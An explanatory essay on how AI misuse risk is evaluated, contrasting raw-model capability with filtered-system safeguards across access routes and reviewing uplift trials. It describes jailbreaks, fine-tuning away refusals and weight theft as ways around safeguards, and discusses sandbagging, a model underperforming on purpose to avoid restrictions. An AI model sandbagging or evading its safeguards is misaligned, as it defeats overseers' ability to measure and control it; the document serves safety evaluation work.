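# Model capability thresholds, system safeguards and the risk question an AI evaluation answers

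## Models, systems and the safeguards around them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves when people use it. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories run these evaluations before and after a release. Much of the testing focuses on a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. The result depends heavily on whether testers use the bare model, with anything that might limit it removed, or the product that customers use, with its filters running. A harmful request may succeed in one test and fail in the other, and both results can be correct.

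A *model* is the trained neural network. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. They are stored as a file, which anyone with access can copy. A *system* is a model together with the filters, monitoring, tools, account checks and instructions that surround it in use. GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, is a model, and ChatGPT running on Astra is a system. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make the same distinction in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* and add that one model can underpin many systems with different risks. Behaviour learned in training, such as declining certain requests, belongs to the model.

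Two systems built on the same model can perform very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, reports results on a set of tasks that called for proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a given software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive configuration for vetted security defenders.

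### One request through a product

Suppose someone with no security credentials uses an ordinary ChatGPT account to ask for a working attack on a browser flaw that the browser's maker has not yet fixed. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the release, describes the company's protection as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection afterwards. The system card has enough detail to trace the request through these layers.

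What the user can obtain depends first on the account. Individuals can verify their identity, and organisations can apply for their teams, to receive the more permissive configuration. The user in the example has done neither and gets standard access. These checks are records and rules on the company's servers, outside the weights. OpenAI also trained a stricter refusal policy into Astra's weights, and the company uses a switch outside the weights to turn it on for accounts it judges to be higher-risk.

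Next, a fast classifier checks whether the message concerns cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. It does not judge whether the request is harmful. A request for a browser exploit concerns cybersecurity, so the classifier escalates it to a second, specially trained model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. In this design, the system applies any block to the answer rather than to the flagged request. A developer could also set an input filter to reject a request before the main model receives it. In both designs, the filter is software separate from the main model's weights.

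The request then reaches Astra, where the safeguard is in the model's weights. *Refusal training* adjusts those weights using many examples of harmful requests until the model declines such requests. For biological requests, OpenAI keeps refusal training separate from classifier training so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

A user whose request is refused may try a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a system to give help its safeguards should block, for instance by presenting the exploit as a scene in a novel. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for prompts that get past the refusal training, and it tests the model against them without the other production safeguards. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written these prompts to break earlier GPT models,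 so the share that got through, about one in twelve, doesn't show how often Astra would fail in ordinary use, but it is reason enough not to rely on refusal training alone.

If the jailbreak works, Astra begins to write the exploit, and the output filters check what it writes. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which monitor patterns of activity inside the network while it produces text. When a pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or ends it. The safety reasoner sorts flagged responses by type of threat and blocks those in the high-risk categories. For users outside the trusted-access programme, the restrictions cover chained exploit development, which is close to what this user wants. These filters are not part of Astra's weights. Although the activation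 classifiers monitor the network's internal activity, OpenAI trains them separately for each model, and a copy of the weights would not include them.

Monitoring continues after the conversation has ended. A user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions and accounts, into something harmful, and a filter that judges one response at a time may miss it. OpenAI therefore also looks at the account. Repeated attempts at exploit chaining can bring on a deeper automated review, in some cases a human one, and the company may then tighten the filters for that account, suspend it or ban it. This layer too is outside the weights, and it needs an account to act on. (Another monitor looks for Astra acting beyond its user's instructions. That is a safeguard against the model's own conduct more than against misuse.)

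### What remains on other access routes

Every step so far assumed that the user reaches the model through OpenAI's servers. An *access route* is the way an actor reaches a model. On some routes there is nothing between the actor and the model, so the route determines which kind of test is relevant.

An *open-weight release* makes a model's weights available for anyone to download. The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered access through its own servers, and finally it made the weights available for download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer must control the interface to check who users are, restrict inputs and outputs, and oversee how people use the model. Once the weights are released, they write, safety training is the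 only mitigation that still applies. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI co-developed the framework and publishes open weights itself.

Even that mitigation is fragile, because someone can remove the refusals by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A clinic might use fine-tuning to adapt a model to the style of its own letters. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to train the refusals away. The developer cannot respond by withdrawing the model, because it cannot recall the copies.

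Like refusal training, data filtering is a safeguard that stays with the model file when it is copied. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. According to the evidence that Tse and colleagues review, models trained on filtered data resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training. However, a model that never learned a dangerous procedure can still work with one that the user looks up and pastes in.

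A thief who copies a model's weights from a developer's servers has the same file they could have downloaded if the developer had released it. Companies guard against theft with access controls, limits on outgoing traffic and alarms for attempts to move the weights out, but these measures can't block requests to a stolen copy. The AI company Magic says in its safety policy that its deployment safeguards generally work only while the models are securely in its possession, in a passage reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Magic includes refusal training among these safeguards, presumably because a thief can undo it.

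In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the altered copy through the developer's servers. Because the weights stay with the developer, account checks, filters and monitoring can all remain in place, provided that the developer applies them to the altered copy. But the customer's examples may change what the model refuses to do. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning through a hosted service can override a model's guardrails, and that common, harmless datasets can weaken them unintentionally. Some filters may also work less well than before. OpenAI tunes its activation classifiers to each model because internal patterns differ between models, and fine-tuning may shift those patterns too.

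The table sets the layers against the routes. "No" means that the original developer's layer is absent.

| Layer | Where it sits | Public product | Fine-tuning service | Stolen weights | Open-weight download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Outside the weights | Yes | Yes, if the developer applies them | No | No |
| Input filter | Outside the weights | Yes | Yes, if the developer runs it on the altered copy | No | No |
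| Refusal training | In the weights | Yes | Weaker, depending on the customer's examples | Until the thief trains it away | Until a user trains it away |
| Output filter | Outside the weights | Yes | Yes, if the developer runs it on the altered copy | No | No |
| Later monitoring | Outside the weights | Yes | Yes, if the developer keeps it on | No | No |
| Dangerous material left out of training | In the weights | Yes, where the developer did this | Largely, though new examples can add knowledge | Largely, and harder to undo than refusals | Largely, and harder to undo than refusals |

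A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can build new filters around it, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to do so.

### Testing terms and frontier safety policies

Refusals protect the public, but they also make testing harder, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers therefore make *helpful-only* models, versions that they train or alter to comply with requests. Anthropic used one to test whether its model Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign. The fully trained model refused the tasks, while the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run such a campaign autonomously.

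*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out what a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. A single question typed into a chat window would have revealed little of Astra's ability to attack a well-protected browser. When OpenAI's experts tested this ability, they supplied the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours OpenAI had an exploit that worked on a build lacking some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it had one that worked on the official release.

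*Uplift* is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with the AI than without it. If a student gets just as far with a search engine as with the model, the model provides no uplift, even if its answers are fluent. The comparison needs a fixed baseline, and for biological and chemical threats OpenAI's policy uses the tools available in 2021.

Several of these terms recur in *frontier safety policies*, in which developers publicly state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when those abilities appear. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models and eleven covered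 the security of the weights, but only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities when testing it. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. Companies revise their policies often. METR's comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the current texts, lists version 3.1.

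Most of these policies contain *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A *safeguard assessment* is a judgement of whether a given system's safeguards are enough. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

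## Why the access route decides what to measure

OpenAI's two statements about Astra are compatible, because the threshold concerns the model and the judgement on safeguards concerns the systems through which OpenAI offers it. Someone estimating the risk of misuse can likewise measure either the model or a system. A *raw-model estimate* is meant to show what the model can do for an actor unhindered by safeguards. A *filtered-system measurement* shows what an actor can obtain from a system with its safeguards running. Which of the two is relevant depends on how the actor would reach the model.

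### The argument in three premises

1. The risk of misuse depends on what an actor can obtain from the AI.
2. The access route fixes which safeguards stand in the actor's way.
3. A test informs an estimate of the risk on a route only if the tested object has that route's safeguards, or if the result provably sets a bound on what an actor could obtain there.

If all three hold, estimating misuse of a public product requires measuring the system with its filters on, while estimating the risk from stolen or openly released weights requires an estimate for the model without them.

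The first premise is that a model's ability to do something dangerous is separate from the harm that may result. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, treats such a capability as a potential, with harm also depending on the deployment environment, the user's intent and any filtering of the output. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't improve a poisoner's chances if the poisoner can reach it only through a product that never releases the explanation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a similar condition, forecasting that defenders will face more successful attacks as AI improves, provided that attackers can gain access to it.

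The second premise holds because safeguards that run on the developer's servers don't affect an actor who doesn't need those servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the dividing line at the public release of the weights, when the developer loses those controls. Some access routes, such as a fine-tuning service, keep part of the protection, so neither standard measurement matches them exactly.

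The argument depends mainly on the third premise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes one procedure for both measurements. Testers try to misuse the AI themselves, stopping short of real harm, and see how far they get. This tests the safeguards if they are running, and if there are none, it tests whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. Shah and colleagues call the test without safeguards a special case of the general test. Testers should therefore choose the setting that matches the access route whose risk they want to know.

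A mismatched test can still be useful if it sets a bound. Safeguards only remove help, so an actor can't get more from the filtered system than from the same model without safeguards. A reassuring estimate for the raw model therefore also applies to the product, and an alarming result on the product also applies to a stolen copy. But a high raw score doesn't show that the public can use the ability, and a product's refusal of every dangerous request doesn't show what a thief would have. The bound also requires the raw test to include whatever tools the product supplies, because a model without web search may do worse than a filtered product that has it.

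### An invented example

In this invented example, an attacker attempting a certain crime succeeds 1% of the time without the model, 1.2% with the filtered product and 4% with the raw model. The extra successes on a route equal the number of attackers who use it multiplied by the difference between their success rate and 1%.

If 1,000 attackers use the product, it adds 1,000 × 0.2%, or 2 successes. If the developer releases the weights openly and the same 1,000 attackers download them, the release adds 1,000 × 3%, or 30 successes. For theft, the calculation must also include the chance that it happens. If there is a 2% chance of a theft that gives 20 attackers the weights, the expected addition is 0.02 × 20 × 3%, or 0.012 successes.

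| Route | Attackers | Extra successes, using the right test | Extra successes, using the wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 1,000 | 2 (filtered system) | 30 (raw model) |
| Open release | 1,000 | 30 (raw model) | 2 (filtered system) |
| Theft | 20, with a 2% chance | 0.012 (raw model) | 0.0008 (filtered system) |

A developer that used the raw-model estimate to judge its filtered product would expect 30 extra crimes when there would be 2, and might needlessly withhold a useful product. If it relied on tests of the filtered product to judge an open release, it would expect 2 extra crimes when there would be 30, and it could not recall the copies. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of fifteen. The factor is the same for theft because the number of attackers and the chance of theft are in both calculations and cancel out.

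Reporting uplift as a ratio can hide most of this error. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines one measure of uplift as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. In the invented example, this ratio is 1.2 for the product and 4 for the raw model, a little over a threefold difference. Both ratios include the ten attackers in every thousand who would have succeeded anyway. Subtracting those ten from the successes in each case leaves what the AI adds, which differs fifteenfold.

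The theft figure is small only because the example assumes that theft is unlikely and reaches few people. The example also assumes that all attackers are equally skilled and all successes equally harmful, which is least plausible for theft. People who can steal weights from a well-guarded company are probably more capable than the average customer. The attacker in *FUSE* has general scientific literacy but no expertise or laboratory, and sends queries through a commercial interface. A result for that attacker is a poor guide to what a state intelligence service could do with the weights. As Zhang argues, testers should specify the attacker, including skill, money and time, before they run the test.

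### Forecasts that use the same arithmetic

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) makes a calculation of this kind for lone attackers or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He starts with the number of people in the relevant groups, then estimates what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share could carry out the rest of the plan, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic and how many people would die.

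In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%, and also helps with planning the attack. Righetti estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the higher probability is wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records, put the increase at 0.1% to 0.6%.

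Righetti labels every AI scenario "pre-mitigation" to help decision-makers judge the value of safeguards. The 1% therefore applies when attackers can use the AI unhindered. Quoting it as the risk from a filtered chatbot would repeat the first error in the invented example. Righetti also assumes that more people would try if they knew AI improved their chances, and he doubles the rate for the graduates. The invented example kept the number of attackers at 1,000 on both routes, so it may understate the difference between a product and an open release.

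The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate, with and without safeguards, the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if frontier models also had to have closed weights and be protected against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

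On these forecasts, the measures together cut the added risk from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, more than ninefold. The filters don't account for all of this reduction, since a DNA supplier that screens its orders also hinders an attacker who has stolen the weights. The figures are opinions about a hypothetical model, but they show that experts expected the danger from the same ability to depend heavily on the barriers between it and the people who wanted it.

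*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer can also combine the two kinds of evidence in a single estimate. The developer first estimates the existing risk without the AI assistant, then the risk from a version without safeguards, and tests the safeguards to estimate how far they lower that second risk. The deployment adds the difference between the lowered risk and the existing risk. With the invented numbers, the developer would start from the raw 4%, find that the safeguards remove 2.8 of the 3 added percentage points, and arrive at 1.2%. This satisfies the third premise, because the two results together describe an object with the route's safeguards. However, an error in either test carries through to the estimate.

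### Four combinations of capability and refusal

The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) makes the fullest case for taking both measurements. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the paper published that July, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that either measurement alone can mislead. They use "mitigation" to mean any safety measure, including refusal training and filters. A pre-mitigation evaluation corresponds to a raw-model estimate, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests the AI with its safety measures in place.

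One way to sort models is by how much dangerous ability they have and how often they comply with dangerous requests. Each of the four combinations of high and low calls for a different response.

| Dangerous ability | Compliance with dangerous requests | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Offer the model through a controlled interface, and keep the weights secure |
| High | High | Strengthen the safeguards |
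| Low | Low | Broader access may be safe |
| Low | High | Rely on the lack of ability for now, and improve the safeguards before a more capable model arrives |

The products in the first and third rows both refuse dangerous requests, so a test of refusals alone can't distinguish them, even though stolen weights would be dangerous only in the first case. A test of ability alone can't distinguish the first row from the second, although only the second product gives dangerous help when asked.

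Bowen and colleagues illustrated the scheme with a study of chemical knowledge in four models from 2024. To measure ability, they used multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a public test of potentially hazardous chemistry knowledge. To measure compliance, they turned the questions into realistic requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. They classed ability as high if a model answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, and compliance as high if it complied with more than 20% of the requests.

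OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with fewer than 15%. Under the paper's thresholds, o1 was suitable for a controlled interface as long as OpenAI protected its weights, while GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might have been safe even with broader access. No model fell into the fourth group. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models with different safeguards, so these figures are not a guide to any current product.

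The study was also weaker than the argument it illustrated. The researchers had no access to unprotected models, so they gave the multiple-choice test to the public versions, reasoning that the questions were too harmless to set off the safety filters. That may be right, but a model that withheld answers to some questions would have scored too low. Even a correct score measures exam knowledge, which is quite different from the ability to help someone make a weapon. In the terms of the third premise, the researchers tested models with the product's safeguards and treated the result as information about models without them.

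Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds were arbitrary, and the choice affects the conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was five points below the threshold for high ability. If the threshold had been 50%, the advice for that model would have changed from considering broader access to guarding the weights. The compliance rate also doesn't measure how much usable help an attacker got, because a compliant answer may be wrong. Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation. That description fits, because the exercise shows how to combine two results but establishes little about the four models.

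Their review of what companies published has a firmer basis. By early 2025, OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of its models but not of the protected ones, and Google had reported results only for the protected Gemini 1.5. Among open-weight developers, Meta gave a one-sentence assurance about Llama 3.1, Alibaba published basic tests with safeguards in place, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1. Anyone could download these three models, so the raw models needed to be measured, but outsiders had no detailed estimate of what they could do.

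Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies report both measurements and disclose, at a minimum, whether a model exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance. They also want government security institutes to have access to unprotected models. In a later reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) address part of the same problem by asking developers to specify the exact model version they tested and the safety measures active during the test. Readers need to know which safeguards were on to match a score to an access route. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues' concern that a company that reports only protected results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

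### When one test is enough

Sometimes one test answers the risk question for every access route. Suppose that in the invented example attackers succeed 1% of the time even with the raw model. Then the product, open release and theft all add nothing to their chances, and the strength of the filters and the security of the weights make no difference to this particular danger. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues call this kind an "inability" safety case. A developer needs the other kind they describe only if it can't make this argument. In that other kind, the evidence comes from attempts to defeat the safeguards.

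The shortcut works only if the test of the helpful-only model also covers whatever an actor could add, including further training and better tools. A model that fails a task on its own may succeed after someone fine-tunes it on the right examples, and people who have the weights can keep trying for years after the test.

For the most capable models, it is becoming hard to show convincingly that they lack a dangerous capability. Zhang cites Anthropic's February 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6. After extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Astra has already reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, so a finding of inability isn't available for that danger. Such a finding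 remains useful for smaller models, and for dangers where frontier models are still weak.

Tests of a filtered product can be enough to rule out releasing its model's weights openly. If they already show more risk than the developer will accept, an open release would be at least as dangerous, so the developer doesn't need a separate estimate for the raw model.

### When filters fail

The product adds 2 extra crimes rather than 30 only if its filters work. Suppose that a share of attackers get past the filters and receive everything the raw model can offer, while the rest receive nothing. The product's added success rate is then that share multiplied by 3 percentage points, so the invented figure of 0.2 points corresponds to one attacker in fifteen getting through. If a reliable jailbreak spreads until half of them get through, the product adds 15 crimes, and if all of them do, it adds 30.

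Testing is needed to show how much of a model's capability attackers get once they bypass its safeguards, because an awkward jailbreak might leave the model confused and less useful. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the strongest model they tested kept most of its ability when jailbroken. For such models, product risk moves towards the figure measured without safeguards as more attackers get past the filters.

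Jailbreaks are consistent with the argument from access routes, because its first premise concerns what an actor can obtain, and an actor with a working jailbreak can obtain more. But they change how a developer should use a measurement of the filtered system. The measurement holds for the attacks that people knew or could devise at the time, and it may go out of date within weeks. A good measurement therefore also has to establish how much effort a bypass takes. An estimate for the raw model adds information about how bad things would be if the filters failed.

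A product whose filters have failed still differs from an open release, because the developer can repair the filters or withdraw the model. The invented example would result in 30 successes only if the developer did neither in time.

### When both results are too low

Testers who attack a filtered product may miss a jailbreak that a more persistent attacker would find, and testers who examine the raw model may use poor prompts, too little computing power or the wrong tools. Either measurement may therefore be only a lower bound on what an actor could obtain.

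This is a serious problem for the raw-model estimate, because the third premise allows that estimate to stand in for a product test only as an upper bound. Suppose testers in the invented example find a raw success rate of 2.5% when the true figure is 4%. They would predict 15 extra successes from an open release, but 30 would occur. If they found no improvement over 1%, they would declare the model harmless on every route and be wrong about each one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

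Taken strictly, that would mean the word "provably" in the third premise applies to almost nothing. In practice, developers settle for a margin. Shah and colleagues note that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers, so they compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. If testers with these advantages still fail, an ordinary attacker will probably fail too. This is evidence for a bound, and its strength depends on whether the testers' advantages outweigh real attackers' extra time and numbers.

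The possibility of error also bears on whether a developer should have to measure both the raw model's ability and the strength of its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argue that each measurement supplies information the other lacks. A developer that relies on low ability doesn't learn whether its safeguards would be good enough for a more advanced successor, and one that relies on strong safeguards can't judge how much harm would follow if they failed or if someone got around them. Bowen and colleagues are replying to the view that a single sufficient argument is enough, because the filters don't matter if the raw model can't do the harm, and what the raw model can do doesn't matter if the filters hold.

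The first half of the reply is the weaker one. Testing the filters on a harmless model is useful practice for the next release, but it does little to make the present release safer, and a small developer could reasonably spend the money elsewhere. The second half is much harder to answer, because working filters are sufficient only against people who reach the model through them. Someone could also steal the developer's copy of the weights, and a test of the filters provides no evidence about what a thief could do with them.

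## Estimating what the unprotected model can do

To estimate what a thief could do with a model's weights, testers have to remove every safeguard and supply every aid that the thief could. They choose an attacker and a task, obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and switch off the filters around it. They then get the best performance from it that the attacker could, and compare the result with what people achieve without the model. Mistakes at most of these steps make the model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error because developers use the estimate as an upper bound.

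### Choosing the attacker and the task

Testers can rarely have a model attempt the real task, since completing it would mean making a weapon. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's report on its members' testing, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes three substitutes. A developer can compare the new model's scores with those of an older model whose risk it has already judged. It can test one ability, such as laboratory skill, whose absence experts believe holds attackers back. Or it can simulate a large part of the attack, giving the model to some participants and not to others. A simulation takes the most time and people, but it gives the most direct evidence.

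A written test may be too easy to be informative. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk have quickly become saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum and clearly above human experts. These tests can no longer distinguish a model that can recall textbook facts from one that could guide somebody through the practical work.

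A model may also reach the right answer in a way the testers didn't intend. Anthropic tested its two Claude 4 models on pathogen analysis tasks that it intended them to solve by long reasoning with specialist tools. On some, the models could score very highly by searching the literature or recalling what they learned in training. Testers can't tell this from the score alone, so they have to read the transcripts.

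Scoring the parts of a task separately creates a different error. In the same series of tests, the models could design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly, or fragments that would pass the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA, but never fragments that did both. Separate scores would have made the models look closer to completing the task than they were.

### Removing refusals and filters

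A helpful-only model may still refuse some tasks. Suppose a model receives 100 tasks, completes 50, fails 20 and refuses 30. Counting the refusals as failures gives a score of 50%, but the model's success rate without refusals could be anything from 50% to 80%. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 50 out of 70, or 71%, which is right only if those tasks are as hard as the others. They may well be harder, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous requests.

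An open refusal is easy to find in a transcript, but a vague or incomplete answer is harder to interpret because a grader may mistake reluctance for ignorance. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of a long virology task, Anthropic gave that part to a helpful-only model derived from Sonnet 4 and combined the results.

A helpful-only variant isn't always stronger than the finished model. On another long virology task, the finished Claude 4 models scored higher than the helpful-only variants. The variants may have lost some skill in training, or Anthropic may have made them from less finished models. Removing safeguards from a model can't reduce what an actor obtains from it, but a helpful-only variant is a slightly different model. Testers should therefore run both versions and keep the higher score.

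Deployment filters are simpler to remove because they are separate software. The developer must still confirm that they are off, since an answer a filter cuts short can look like one the model couldn't finish.

### Bringing out the ability

Evaluators always test a model with some software around it. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. To work through a long task, it needs a *harness*, the software that gives it the task, runs its tools and controls how much of its earlier work stays in the model's input.

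The choice of harness can change a score. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of harmless logic puzzles in a basic harness and 95% in one that keeps a better record of its earlier work. The puzzles contain nothing for safeguards to block, so the gap of 35 percentage points comes from the harness.

An evaluator comparing this model with other companies' models might run them all in the basic harness so that none has an advantage. To estimate the danger from stolen weights, though, the evaluator would want the higher figure from the better harness, provided the thief could build or copy one as good. A raw-model estimate therefore means testing the model without safeguards but with capability aids.

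Testers should give the model the same aids an attacker would have. Anthropic ran one set of biology questions on the Claude 4 models without search or bioinformatics tools, which an attacker could easily add. Testers can also give the model too much help. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised its score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. The best-of-30 score would be the better choice for a software exploit, because an attacker can run each attempt and see whether it works.

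When scores rise as testers put in more effort, the earlier elicitation was weak. If scores are still rising when the testers stop, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Further training on the dangerous subject can raise the score again, which matters most for estimating the worst case of an open release.

A model might also do badly on purpose, for example if it had learned that high scores on tests of dangerous abilities lead to restrictions. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, and better prompts may not expose it. Testers can look for a model that does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills. They can also train it briefly on the task. If its score jumps after too few examples to teach it anything new, it probably had the ability already. Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 isn't capable enough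 of deception to invalidate the company's evidence about sabotage by the model. That judgement will be harder to defend for more capable models, and the Frontier Model Forum expects developers to pay more attention to abilities that could make tests unreliable.

### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition trial measured uplift on a written task. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company gives trusted parties an unprotected version in limited cases like this to assess the most the technology can do.

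Anthropic set its threshold for this trial at an uplift of 2.8 times. Because the controls averaged 25%, participants using Claude would have needed to average 70% to reach it. The last column of the table shows how much the uplift would change if the true average were at either end of the published range.

| Model used | Average score | Uplift over controls | Uplift across the range, with controls fixed at 25% |
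|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 25% | 1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 times | 1.2 to 2.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 times | 2.0 to 3.0 times |
| Level needed to reach the threshold | 70% | 2.8 times | – |

The ranges are wide because few people took part. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, reports groups of 8 to 10 participants and lists no such trial for the other six companies. In a group that small, one unusually good or bad plan moves the average by several points. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving the range would take about four times as many people.

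Opus 4's average was below the threshold of 2.8, but its range extended above 2.8. The controls' average was uncertain too. If they had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been 2.86 times their score. The trial therefore couldn't establish that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. Sonnet 4's range was well below 2.8, so the company was comfortable ruling out the need for them for that model.

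The percentages are grades for written plans and don't measure anyone's chance of obtaining a weapon. All the participants who used Opus 4 still made critical errors. The ratio also can't exceed four, because the controls scored 25% and a perfect plan would score 100%.

The *Risk Report* gives this trial's results for Opus 4, although Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model when the company published the report in February 2026. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for the newer model. It requires the stronger safeguards for every model whose general capabilities are similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and it uses automated tests to check this. It saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards.

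This is a sensible way to decide whether Opus 4.6 needs the safeguards, because a new trial would have been unlikely to change the answer. But 2.53 is probably too low an estimate of what Opus 4.6 can do. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one of the long virology tasks, up from 0.72 for Opus 4, but there is no established way to convert that rise into uplift for a person. Someone deciding how much to spend on guarding the weights of Opus 4.6 would need to know how large the danger is, and the old trial doesn't show that.

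Anthropic later ran a virology trial that did include Opus 4.6. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a second-hand summary of the results, participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for those using the newer Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are error counts, so they can't replace the missing uplift ratio.

### The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues

A good plan may still fail in the laboratory, where success also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't convey. Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift, but it had only eight participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind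 and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so this is a null result.

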